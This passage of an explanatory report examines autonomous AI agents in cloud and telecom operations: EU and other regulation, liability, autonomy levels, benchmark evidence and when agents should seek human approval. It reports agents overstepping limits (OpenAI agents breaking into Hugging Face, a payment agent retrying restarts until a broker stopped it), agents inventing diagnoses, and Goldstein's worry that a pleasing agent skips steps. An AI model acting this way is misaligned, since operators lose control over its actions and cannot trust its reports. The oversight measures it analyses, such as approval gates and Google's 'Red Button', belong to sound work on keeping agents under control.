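DeepMind's cooling controller is harder to classify. Its purpose is to save energy, which counts as performance optimisation, but a failure could overheat equipment. The definition includes danger to property, while the exception that brings optimisation software back in is limited to health and safety. An agent that restarts servers for a hospital raises a different problem, because an outage might endanger patients even though the agent's stated purpose is efficiency.

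Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and stop it in a safe state. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendments left Article 14 unchanged.

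Article 14 of the EU AI Act ties the amount of human oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. It does not require a person to approve every action, and it requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. An L4 system could therefore comply if trained staff can follow what it does and halt it safely, while an L3 system might not if its approver is untrained and has no time to read the requests. The Act leaves the operator to work out what a safe state is, for example during a half-finished rollback.

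Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is longer than the 72 days Anthropic took to discover the false police tip, but it might not have covered the January intrusion, which Anthropic found in August.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendments moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU product safety laws. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slow progress in setting up the bodies that will supervise and assess AI systems.

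A system already in use on the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Operators often give an agent a new model, new tools or new instructions. How long an older agent stays exempt could depend on whether such an update counts as a significant design change.

European Union law already requires companies that provide or use AI, including ordinary operations agents, to take steps to help their staff understand it. Companies no longer have to ensure a particular level of knowledge. For the payment team, these steps could include training engineers in how the agent tends to fail.

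### NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 is a 2022 EU directive on cybersecurity, which each member state has to write into its own law. It covers organisations in important sectors, including most medium-sized and large providers of cloud services and data centres. They must manage the risks to their systems with measures that include access control, backups, recovery plans and supplier checks. Senior management has to approve and oversee these measures, and member states must make it possible to hold managers liable.

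An incident under NIS2 is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so it does not have to be an attack. An operator that becomes aware of a significant incident must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of that notification. A 2024 regulation that implements NIS2 counts a cloud service incident as significant if, for example, the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It also calls for cloud providers to log privileged access and changes to critical configuration, where appropriate.

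The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025. They must test their systems, record all technology incidents and report the major ones. They must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. When firms restore backups on their own systems, DORA also requires those systems to be separate from the source. PocketOS, which DORA does not cover, lacked that separation.

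A bank that rents its computing from a cloud provider remains fully responsible for its duties under DORA. European supervisors can also examine the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

Neither law specifies which actions an agent may take alone. Both require operators to control risks and recover from failures, and let them choose whether to use an engineer, a script or an agent. This keeps the rules usable as technology changes, but an authority that objects to how much an operator lets an agent do alone has to argue that this is poor risk management.

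### NIST and the Manchester Compact

Standards from NIST, the US standards institute, are voluntary for most private companies, but US federal agencies must apply its basic security controls to their own systems. In August 2025 it proposed versions of these controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026, besides its concept paper on agent identity, it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security.

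The proposed controls would give operators a common checklist, and customers could write them into contracts. For now, companies have to adapt standards meant for other software. In May the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners described the relevant standards as immature and pointed organisations to NIST guidance on "zero trust", an approach in which a system verifies every request, even those from inside the company's network.

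The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The proposed agreement would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

### Who is legally responsible

An agent cannot be fined or sued, so responsibility stays with companies and people. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a fare, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The case was a small claim about advice, so it does not settle what happens when an agent damages a system, but a company that blamed its agent would face the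 same objection.

An agent's failure may involve several companies, including the model's developer, the agent's seller, a tool provider and the operator. IMDA holds that organisations remain accountable for what the agents they deploy do, and advises them to cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts. If a supplier will not provide logs of tool calls or narrowly limited credentials, IMDA suggests finding another product or giving the agent less to do. An operator whose contract lacks such terms may be held accountable for a decision it cannot investigate.

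The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a written policy that states who within the company owns each risk. Such a policy defines an engineer's job, but it cannot transfer the company's legal duties to her.

A new EU product liability directive will help some victims. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files without proving that the manufacturer was negligent, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Businesses cannot claim under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. If an agent in Europe destroyed a car rental firm's bookings, as happened at PocketOS, the firm would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary negligence law.

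### When an agent takes down a cloud service

The texts give different answers to four practical questions:

| Text | Who is responsible | Which actions need a person | What to record | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners (advice) | Whoever the organisation's policy names | High-impact actions, as the operator classifies them | Prompts, tool calls, reasoning, decisions and actions | No duty; share information about threats |
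| IMDA (advice) | The organisation that deploys the agent, with duties shared by contract | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Each step, with high-risk activities first | No duty; alert staff inside the organisation |
| AI Act, high-risk systems only (law, from December 2027) | Provider for design, deployer for use | None in advance for infrastructure; people must be able to override and stop the system | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Serious incidents |
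| NIS2 (law) | The operator and its management | None named | Privileged access and critical configuration changes, for cloud providers | Significant incidents, starting within 24 hours |
| DORA (law) | The financial firm, even if a supplier fails | None named | All technology incidents | Major incidents, starting within 4 hours of classification |

Suppose a large cloud company in Ireland runs a database service for other businesses, including a bank. At 2 p.m. on a Monday, the company's operations agent applies a wrong network setting and no customer can reach the service. The change was within the agent's envelope because the company had classified network settings as reversible. Engineers restore the old setting at 3:30.

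The cloud company is responsible under NIS2, no matter who made the agent. Its managers may have to explain why they accepted an envelope that allowed one change to disconnect every customer. The bank has its own duties under DORA and remains responsible for them even if its supplier is at fault. A shop that lost 90 minutes of sales has to rely on its contract for compensation, and cloud contracts often offer only a credit against the next bill.

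No binding rule required a person to approve the change. The agent exists to automate operations, so it is probably not a safety component, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply even after December 2027. Under either set of guidance, whether the agent needed approval depends on how the company classified the action. The company considered only whether engineers could reverse the setting, but a reversible change can still do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it. If the company had also considered the number of customers affected, the agent would have needed a person's approval.

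The company's logs should show the configuration change and the account that made it. They won't necessarily show what the agent had read or which alternatives it rejected, though the Five Eyes agencies would want both on record.

The outage passes the 30-minute threshold at 2:30. If the company recognises this at once, it has until 2:30 on Tuesday to send its early warning and until 2:30 on Thursday to send the fuller notification. If engineers had restored the service after 20 minutes, the outage would not have met that threshold, though it might still have met others, such as a large financial loss. The bank has to decide separately whether the outage was major for its own customers.

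Even if the agent were high-risk, the AI Act might not require a report. Its definition of a serious incident includes disruption of critical infrastructure only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible", and this one lasted 90 minutes. For Annex III systems, the Act also exempts providers from most of its reporting duty if they already report under equivalent EU rules.

The authorities may therefore learn about the agent only from the final report under NIS2, which must give the likely root cause but need not say whether an AI system made the decision. Amazon attributed the Cost Explorer outage to "misconfigured access controls", and a report could truthfully give a cause like that without mentioning the agent.

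## How much autonomy is in use, and how well it works

No public register shows how many cloud and network operators let software act alone, and companies need not mention AI in the incident reports they send to regulators. The available figures come from research papers, surveys of telecom operators and a few companies' accounts of their own systems. Malik cites surveys in which fewer than 15% of enterprises had reached "meaningful autonomous operations", a phrase with no fixed meaning. In each of the more detailed counts, most AI systems in operations still advise people or investigate for them.

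### Research systems

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operations systems built on language models. They rated each one from L0 to L4 by the most autonomous thing it did in its tests, not by what its designers hoped it would do later. Fourteen were copilots (L1), six were read-only investigators (L2), none were supervised operators (L3), and two ran bounded closed loops (L4).

STRATUS, one of the two L4 systems, was tested only in simulated clouds. The other, Nissist, follows troubleshooting guides written by engineers. It carries out the steps its software supports and leaves the rest to the on-call engineer.

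The audit counts only published research, so we can't tell from it what companies actually run. Its 22 entries don't include Malik's system or Google's AI Operator, though both can act without approval. The lack of entries at L3 is also misleading, because LaunchDarkly's agents already work at that level, preparing repairs for an engineer to approve.

Zhao and colleagues also grade the evidence for each system:

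| Grade | What the researchers did | What this can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0: concept | Described a design | The design is feasible | Whether it works |
| E1: benchmark | Tested it on public or constructed data, often with faults they had injected | Which method is more accurate | How it handles failures that arise naturally |
| E2: production replay | Tested it on records of past production incidents | Accuracy on a realistic mix of incidents | How it would do without hindsight |
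| E3: deployment or user study | Put it into a live workflow or had engineers try it | People use it | Whether outcomes improved |
| E4: controlled outcome | Compared recovery and harm in production, in a trial planned beforehand | It improved outcomes there | Whether it would do so elsewhere |

A grade applies only to the part researchers tested. For example, if a company used a tool for a year to collect incident data, but researchers tested the model's diagnoses only on old records, the evidence for those diagnoses is still E2.

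Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence and none has E4. Most of the E3 evidence concerns advice or investigation. Nissist's E3 evidence comes from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, and STRATUS has E1 evidence. Trials are harder to arrange for systems that act, because their mistakes can interrupt customers' service rather than just waste an engineer's time.

### Level 4 in telecom networks

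Telecom operators have their own scale of autonomy from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. At Level 0 people run the network by hand with some monitoring tools. Software assists them at Level 1 and takes over parts of the work at Level 2. At Level 3 it helps people make decisions but still relies on their oversight, and at Level 4 it makes the decisions itself. A TM Forum report that Nokia distributes calls the move from Level 3 to Level 4 a "significant leap". At Level 5 software would make the decisions across all parts of the network.

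Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that TM Forum presented 37 certifications in November 2025 for progress toward Level 4. TM Forum's own announcement, in TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025), gives the number as 35, for 21 operator networks. Certificates are also available for Levels 2 and 3, so neither number is a count of Level 4 networks. A year later, TM Forum awarded more than 35 others, according to *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026).

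A Level 4 validation covers one kind of work. Tanner's *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management* reports that the Malaysian operator DNB and its supplier Ericsson already had one when they obtained another for handling faults in the radio network. TM Forum's *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* likewise refers to Level 4 "in specific network domains". The same operator can also score differently from one task to the next. China Mobile and the Thai operator AIS each scored 4.0 for saving energy in the radio network but 3.6 for keeping the core network stable, according to Bain & Company's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*.

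Some tasks are much safer to hand over to software than others. If software turns off too much radio equipment at night, a few customers have a weak signal until it turns the equipment back on. The core network connects everyone, so a wrong change there could cut off the whole country. An operator can therefore be at Level 4 for turning off radio equipment while its engineers approve every change to the core network. In TM Forum's *New AN level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4*, Rahul Kumar of IBM Consulting says that only 6% of operators claim to have Level 4 networks.

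According to TM Forum's March 2026 report, most operators are between Levels 2 and 3. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% said their company was at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. That difference amounts to two or three people, which is too few to show progress.

Accenture, a consultancy, estimated much lower levels of autonomy, with 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1. Different definitions could explain part of the gap. TM Forum considers its own assessment tool too subjective and general, and is revising it.

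Operators report gains from autonomy, though usually without a comparison group. China Mobile says that reaching Level 4 in its operations centres cut average repair times by 30% and its need for back-office maintenance staff by more than 30%. In a trial in eastern Indonesia, Telkomsel cut repair times by 6%. TM Forum promotes autonomy but has also become more careful about agents. Daws (2026) reports in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* that the forum urged operators in September to limit agents' authority and verify their actions.

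### What "qualified" means in Malik's results

Malik reports a far larger gain in a cloud network with more than 12 million devices, which moved over about 18 months from scripts and rules to agents that act alone. The average time to resolve an incident fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes for the incidents that agents handled. The agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without a person, and on-call engineers got back 40% of their time. Malik also reports that autonomous actions caused no incidents of severity 1 or 2, the most serious grades.

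A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), describes how incidents qualify for autonomous resolution. An intake agent first classifies each incident, adds information about the network and past faults, and decides whether the system can resolve this kind of incident alone. If not, the incident goes to a person. Agents may also hand over an incident later if they have little confidence in their diagnosis, the incident looks unfamiliar, or the repair could affect too much of the network.

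The 96.6% is therefore a success rate on incidents that the system was built to handle and had accepted. Malik does not give the share of all incidents that qualify, and the system's practical value depends heavily on that share. At the same 96.6% success rate, the agents would resolve 1,449 of the network's 3,000 daily incidents (48%) if half qualify, and 290 (just under 10%) if a tenth do.

The group began with 12 categories of incident and expanded to 47 over six months. Malik recommends starting with "boring problems", which are frequent and simple, because they provide plenty of data and mistakes have minor consequences. This is sensible, but makes the high success rate less surprising. People still handle new and rare failures.

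The speed comparison has weaknesses too. The 10.2 hours is an earlier average for common categories, and Malik gives no figure for similar incidents that engineers handled during the same months. The group also standardised its rules and spent three months restructuring its telemetry, which would probably have helped engineers as well. But even if these changes alone had halved the time to about 5 hours, the agents would still have been 60 times faster, so they almost certainly account for most of the speedup on the incidents they handled.

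Agents acted alone for at most 11 of the 18 months, so the clean safety record covers less time than it seems to. The group spent the first seven months standardising rules and building a system that only made recommendations, the next five gradually granting authority, and the last six adding categories.

The record also leaves out small mistakes. According to the companion paper, the system made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. At 1,000 cases a day, that could be up to 50 unnecessary repairs. Customers may not notice a router restarting if another one takes over its traffic, but the network has less spare capacity until the restart finishes.

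### A controlled trial without a language model

The strongest evidence that software can act well on its own comes from Azure's Narya. Zhao and colleagues call it the only E4 result in the research they reviewed.

Narya predicts that a physical server is about to fail and decides what to do about the virtual machines on it. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a correct prediction that led to no action. Software gave one server a 70% chance of failing. The server crashed 31 hours later, and 17 virtual machines went offline for more than an hour.

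Azure at first gave the same treatment to every server that it predicted would fail. It stopped placing new virtual machines on the server and tried to move the existing ones while they kept running. After seven days it forcibly moved any that remained, then sent the server for repair. This was wasteful when the prediction was wrong or the fault needed only a quick reboot. Because every server got the same treatment, nobody could tell whether another treatment would have worked better.

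Narya tests different responses to a predicted failure by assigning them to servers at random. For one type of failure, it might do nothing to 10% of the servers, stop placing new virtual machines on 60%, and move existing ones off the other 30%. It then compares how often customers' virtual machines were interrupted under each response. Because the assignment is random, differences between the servers are unlikely to explain the result.

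One version of Narya keeps testing until the difference between actions is statistically clear, then always uses the best one. The other, called a "bandit", uses the better action more often as results arrive, so fewer customers get the worse one. It also keeps trying the alternatives, since new hardware or software can change which action works best.

The measure is the annual interruption rate:

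$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\text{interruptions}}{\text{total days that virtual machines ran}} \times 365 \times 100$$

This is the number of interruptions a year per 100 virtual machines. If 1,000 machines run for 30 days and have 10 interruptions in total, the rate is about 12.

Narya's first 15 months in production included nine experiments, each on a different type of failure. On average, Narya reduced interruptions by 26% compared with the fixed treatment. The best choice of actions would have reduced them by 35%, so Narya achieved about three quarters of the available improvement. Microsoft's *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* reports that a successor, in operation since 2024, reduced reboots further, by more than 36%.

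The 26% reduction is better established than Malik's figures, though it sounds modest beside them. Malik's group could run a similar trial by sending a random tenth of qualified incidents to engineers and comparing the results. But Narya doesn't have to explain a fault or plan a repair, so its success is much weaker evidence for letting a language model work out its own response.

### How well agents diagnose

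An agent has to find the cause of the payment leak before it can choose a repair. The OpenRCA benchmark tests how well agents find causes, using 335 failures and more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. When it appeared in 2025, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5, solved 11.34% of the cases. *DataTrace* (November 2026) still describes strong models as solving well under half.

An agent can get credit on OpenRCA for a correct final answer even if it guessed. OpenRCA 2.0, from June 2026, has 500 cases and also checks the steps between cause and symptom. Zhao and colleagues report that agents named the right service in 76.0% of cases, but named it and traced a verified causal path in 61.5%. About one in five of the correct answers therefore lacked a verified path. Agents found the complete set of causes in 20.7% of cases.

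In the payment incident, an agent would get the first kind of credit for naming the payment service. For the second, it would have to show that memory filled up, payment calls slowed down, and checkout resent them. The third could require it to find both the leaking release and a retry setting that made the overload worse. Knowing which service failed isn't enough for the agent to choose well between restarting it and rolling it back.

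ORCA-bench, from July 2026, is closer to real on-call work. It sets 1,079 tasks on a live system and gives agents access to telemetry and source code. Zhao and colleagues report that agents invented causes in up to 40% of cases, and that access to the source code changed every measure of performance. An invented cause can do more damage than no answer, because the engineer or the agent may act on it.

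Zhao and colleagues do not name the models behind either set of results, and stronger models have come out since, so the scores probably understate what the best agents can do now. In the main trials by Clark and colleagues, a recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired at least three quarters of the simulated failures. This is consistent with the low score for complete diagnoses, because agents can sometimes repair a fault without understanding it. In STRATUS's tests, for example, several faults disappeared after a restart.

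Other benchmarks may be too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that simple rules did as well as leading diagnosis methods on four public benchmarks. The paper's replacement benchmark contains 1,430 failures of 25 types, selected from 9,152 fault injections. Coding agents also sometimes succeed by luck. *DataTrace* cites research in which 0.5% to 23.2% of their successful attempts, depending on the model, reached a correct fix through a chaotic or unverified process. The models ranked differently by success than by the quality of their work.

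Better procedures can help as much as a better model. In tests of Flow-of-Action, a system that Zhao and colleagues review, agents located 64.01% of faults when they followed standard operating procedures and 35.50% when they chose their own steps. Guidance also helps explain the gap between the benchmarks and Malik's 96.6%. Malik's agents follow written playbooks for familiar incidents, while OpenRCA gives agents far less guidance for diagnosis. Reading only one of these figures could lead an operator to expect too much or too little from an agent.

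### How much a clean record proves

Even a long run without harm leaves some doubt. Suppose each action does harm with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ actions in a row do no harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Wang and colleagues' formula has 3.84 instead because it gives a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions.

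After 10,000 harmless actions, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, an agent that takes 3,000 actions a day would do harm 0.9 times a day on average. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 actions are too few to rule out 0.03%.

At 3,000 actions a day, an agent reaches 10,000 in a little over three days, so it can collect a great deal of evidence in a few months. But the same volume also gives it more chances to do harm. If it takes $k$ actions a day and does no harm for $d$ days, the bound on harmful actions per day is

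$$k \times \frac{3}{kd} = \frac{3}{d}$$

If Malik's agents acted alone for 11 months, a record of no severe incidents is compatible with a true rate of up to three in 11 months, regardless of how many actions they took each day. If only the last six months count, the upper limit is three in six months, or six a year. Whether such a rate would be acceptable depends on how often engineers' own repairs caused severe incidents before, which Malik does not report.

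These calculations assume that every action is an independent trial, but an agent's actions often share a cause. They may depend on the same model, instructions, monitoring data and equipment software. Suppose 10,000 router repairs fall into 50 groups of 200, and all the routers in a group run the same software version. If the version alone determines whether a repair is safe, the agent has completed only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 6%.

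Usually actions are only partly alike. A common approximation for groups of $m$ actions, with correlation $\rho$ between actions in the same group, is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.05, 10,000 actions provide about as much evidence as 913 independent ones. The bound then rises to about 0.33%, which allows ten harmful actions a day instead of 0.9. Operators rarely know the correlation, so they usually can't correct for it.

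A check can fail for the same reason as the action it is supposed to catch. Malik's system requires several runs of a model to agree on critical decisions, but all the runs may use the same faulty measurement. Zhao and colleagues recommend checks that use different evidence or ordinary program logic.

A record is also less useful when conditions change. The 35 categories that Malik's group added have shorter records than the original 12, and the newest have almost none. A model update could introduce a fault that affects all 47 categories at once.

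Shared causes also affect when harm occurs. An average of 0.9 harmful actions a day is about 330 a year. If these were independent, engineers would see roughly one a day and soon find the problem. But if one faulty update caused them all, the agent could run for months without a harmful action and then damage hundreds of devices in an afternoon. A rate limit would contain such a failure even without any earlier sign of it in the agent's record.

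## Deciding how much control to keep

An agent's clean record puts an upper limit on how often it is likely to do harm, but the operator still has to decide how much risk to accept and what to let the agent do before it has a record. People who build and study these systems disagree about both.

### Four positions

Some want a person to decide every consequential change. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) argues that an agent's goals may differ from its user's, and that an agent trying to please will skip an important step to give the user the answer they wanted. Goldstein, a cybersecurity professor and former chief information officer of Chicago, therefore wants a person who understands the system to sign off on whatever goes into production. This sign-off may be the only point at which anyone is responsible for rejecting a change,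 because many companies have spent the past 18 months rewarding their technology teams for adopting AI quickly.

Operators who keep this approval can still benefit from agents. *Google's Gemini SRE Playbook* (Lee, 2026) describes Google's published example of a simulated outage, in which Gemini has wide read access but needs a person's approval for every production change. In Google's own controlled comparison, showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis cut the time to contain an incident by 10%, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a similar approval rule for AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers, though Amazon denies introducing one.

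Others would widen an agent's authority step by step as evidence accumulates. Pan (2026), in *Let the Agent Answer the Page First*, starts from the difference between investigating and repairing. A wrong summary wastes a minute of an engineer's time, but a wrong restart can turn a partial outage into a full one. Pan criticizes teams that ban all agents, even read-only ones, after hearing of one repair script that took down production.

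Pan's agent begins by reporting what it finds. It then drafts actions for approval, and each approval or rejection adds to the record the team later uses to decide whether to promote it. After that it carries out a short list of repairs alone, and finally it may handle a whole class of incidents, though Pan thinks most teams should not go that far for most classes. Google's AI Operator already acts alone on minor incidents but needs approval for critical operations. In KubeFM's *Trusting AI Agents in Production* (2026), an engineer at NeuBird, which sells such agents, calls the approach "earned autonomy".

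A record of approved proposals shows how often engineers agreed with the agent. If they approved proposals without reading them, the record is poor evidence for giving the agent more autonomy. A team also has to record whether each approved action worked.

Boris Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should respond to alerts before people do. In on-call rotations, engineers take turns answering alerts, day and night. Tane says this arrangement exists because only a person could investigate a fault, and that teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking people too often. Agents can now investigate too, so they could check thousands of weak signals, such as a 3% rise in the slowest response times, that teams ignore until something breaks. Agents also write much of the new code, and Tane expects that the time people take to diagnose faults will limit how fast companies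 can release it.

Tane therefore wants agents to investigate every alert, fix what they can, and call an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled. When an agent finds a cause, he still wants it to propose a code change for an engineer to accept or reject, though his diagram also allows automatic repairs. He is building a company, polylane, on these ideas.

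Anthropic uses Claude in this role for failures in the systems that test and release its software. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude reads every relevant alert and applies written criteria to decide whether to call an engineer or wait until morning. Such an agent can do harm even without write access, because a wrong decision to wait leaves a fault running all night.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They compared the benefits and risks described in research and product material across five levels of autonomy, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. They found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. Developers can limit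 an agent that only calls their tools, for example by blocking contact with outsiders, but an agent that creates its own code can open security holes that nobody foresaw.

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the view that artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change, but they argue that people should keep some control even then. They review arguments and do not measure how much harm occurs at each level.

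They support semi-autonomous systems, so their position allows the payment agent, which can use only the tools and amounts its team chose. It would be a reason not to give that agent a general command line. The sharpest disagreement for infrastructure is over Tane's proposal, because agents that respond first will face incidents nobody has seen before.

### Hochstein's reply to Tane

The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein answered Tane a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). Hochstein treats an on-call agent as a control system, since operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy. Ashby's law holds that a controller needs more complexity to handle more kinds of situation. An agent's complexity could therefore let it deal with many faults, but it also makes the agent's behaviour harder for people to predict. Hochstein links the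 worst failures of complex systems to unexpected behaviour by their controls, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

Hochstein expects agents to repair many incidents successfully, then face a complex one they cannot handle. Tane assumes the agents will then call a person, but Hochstein fears they will try a repair, make things worse and try again. When people join, they would have to understand the original fault, the damage from the repairs and the agents' behaviour all at once, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Better models might not help. Hochstein expects them to behave in more complex ways, and cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, pursuing their goal by means no colleague would consider reasonable.

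The disagreement is over whether an agent can tell when an incident is beyond its ability. Tane's plan requires an agent to recognise an unfamiliar incident before it acts, but agents that invent causes in diagnostic tests will sometimes fail to do so. The payment agent behaved, on a small scale, as Hochstein predicts. When its first restart did not fix checkout, it requested a second, and only the broker's limit stopped it.

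Tane suggests that sceptics let an agent investigate their noisiest alert for two weeks and count how often they reach a conclusion it missed. This is an easy and useful test of routine work. But if engineers acknowledge that alert without reading it, most of its alarms are probably false, and an agent that always reported "nothing wrong" would do well. The rare incident that worries Hochstein is also unlikely to happen within those two weeks.

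Google had built a partial answer before the exchange. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a gateway that checks whether other actions are already under way and gives engineers a "Red Button". The button lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval across all of Google's systems. This deals with agents that keep working against the engineers. AI Operator's handover notes also help engineers understand what happened.

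The button helps only once someone realises the agents are the problem. An earlier limit would be to call an engineer after the first failed repair, so that people never inherit more than one. AI Operator instead tries a second plan. This probably resolves more incidents without waking anyone, but it leaves a more tangled system when the second plan also fails. Hochstein doesn't estimate how often this would happen, and engineers working without agents also make incidents worse.

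### What an organisation allows

Both sides of this exchange could agree on what an agent is able to do and still disagree on what it should be allowed to do. A July 2026 framework from ExxonMobil, *Separating Capability from Permission* by Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), gives each its own five-level scale:

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the organisation allows (A) |
|---|---|---|
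| 1 | Give a result when someone calls it | Do one bounded task each time a person asks |
| 2 | Reason and help people decide | Advise, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks people define | Act under supervision, with approval, reversal or other protection against harm |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
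| 5 | Monitor, adapt and run a whole operation | Decide and act within policies people set beforehand |

Reviewers first assess capability, which sets the highest level they may allow. A C3 system can have at most A3. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible damage, whether people can reverse it, and who is accountable. If the risk is unacceptable, they move down a level and ask again. If it is still unacceptable at A1, the company has to redesign the system before using it.

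Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems in use at ExxonMobil. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out why they occurred and runs jobs to fill them. It can do this from a single instruction, which puts it at C4, but the company allows only A3 because a badly chosen job could corrupt data that other systems depend on. Its component agents are each at C3 and reach C4 only when they work together, so reviewers who assessed them one at a time would have underestimated the system as a whole.

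The other system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company keeps it at A2. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and equipment of the wrong size cannot be swapped once it is down a well.

The company can raise or lower the allowed level without reassessing the agent's capability. The data system could drop from A3 to A2 if conditions changed, and rise again once engineers had better ways to roll back changes. This makes it easier to withdraw authority, since nobody has to argue that the agent has become less capable. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

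The examples include no error rates for either system, so they show how the company made its choices but not whether it chose well. The framework also leaves the central judgement, whether the risk is acceptable, to each organisation's own procedure.

### A rule for a single action

One way to make that judgement is to compare costs. Acting without approval may raise the chance of harm, while waiting for approval lets the existing problem continue. Autonomy is cheaper when

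$$(p_{\text{agent}} - p_{\text{approved}}) \times L < D$$

Here $p_{\text{agent}}$ is the probability that an action does harm if the agent takes it alone, $p_{\text{approved}}$ is the probability if a person has to approve it first, $L$ is the loss if harm occurs, and $D$ is the cost of getting approval, including the delay.

Suppose the agent alone does harm 1% of the time, approval reduces this to 0.5%, and waiting costs $2,000 in lost orders. The break-even loss is

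$$L = \frac{\$2{,}000}{0.01 - 0.005} = \$400{,}000$$

If a mistake would cost less than $400,000, the agent should act alone, and if it would cost more, the agent should ask. These numbers and those below are illustrations, not measurements. Applied to two actions, with invented losses, they give:

| | Restart two copies of the payment service | Delete a production database |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the action is wrong | $5,000 | $10 million |
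| Expected cost if the agent acts alone | $50 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost with approval | $25 + $2,000 = $2,025 | $50,000 + $2,000 = $52,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Act alone | Ask |

The case for asking before a deletion is stronger than the table shows, because deletions are rarely urgent. If storing an unused database overnight costs $20, the break-even loss falls to $4,000. Even with approval, the expected loss is $50,000, far more than most deletions are worth. The payment team should therefore also consider keeping the database, or hiding it for a month before deleting it so that a mistake costs much less.

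*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a similar rule for when a model should ask for help. It assumes the reviewer is always right, so a model should act without review only if its chance of being correct is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of review to the cost of an error. If a review costs $2,000 and an error costs $400,000, the threshold is 99.5%, so a model that is right 99% of the time would have to ask.

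*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also counts the reviewer's mistakes. Leaving out the cost of the agent's remaining work, the agent should ask if

$$b < q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

where $b$ is the agent's chance of being right, $q$ is the reviewer's, and $\gamma$ is the cost of asking. With a reviewer who is right 99.5% of the time, the threshold drops to 99%, and the same agent is exactly at break-even. If the reviewer is no better than the agent, asking never pays. A tired approver who accepts everything adds delay and nothing else.

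### Harder cases

Operators rarely know these probabilities. A team would need about 4,700 approved actions and 4,700 unapproved ones to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate of harm from a 0.5% rate. It might collect that many restarts, but never that many database deletions.

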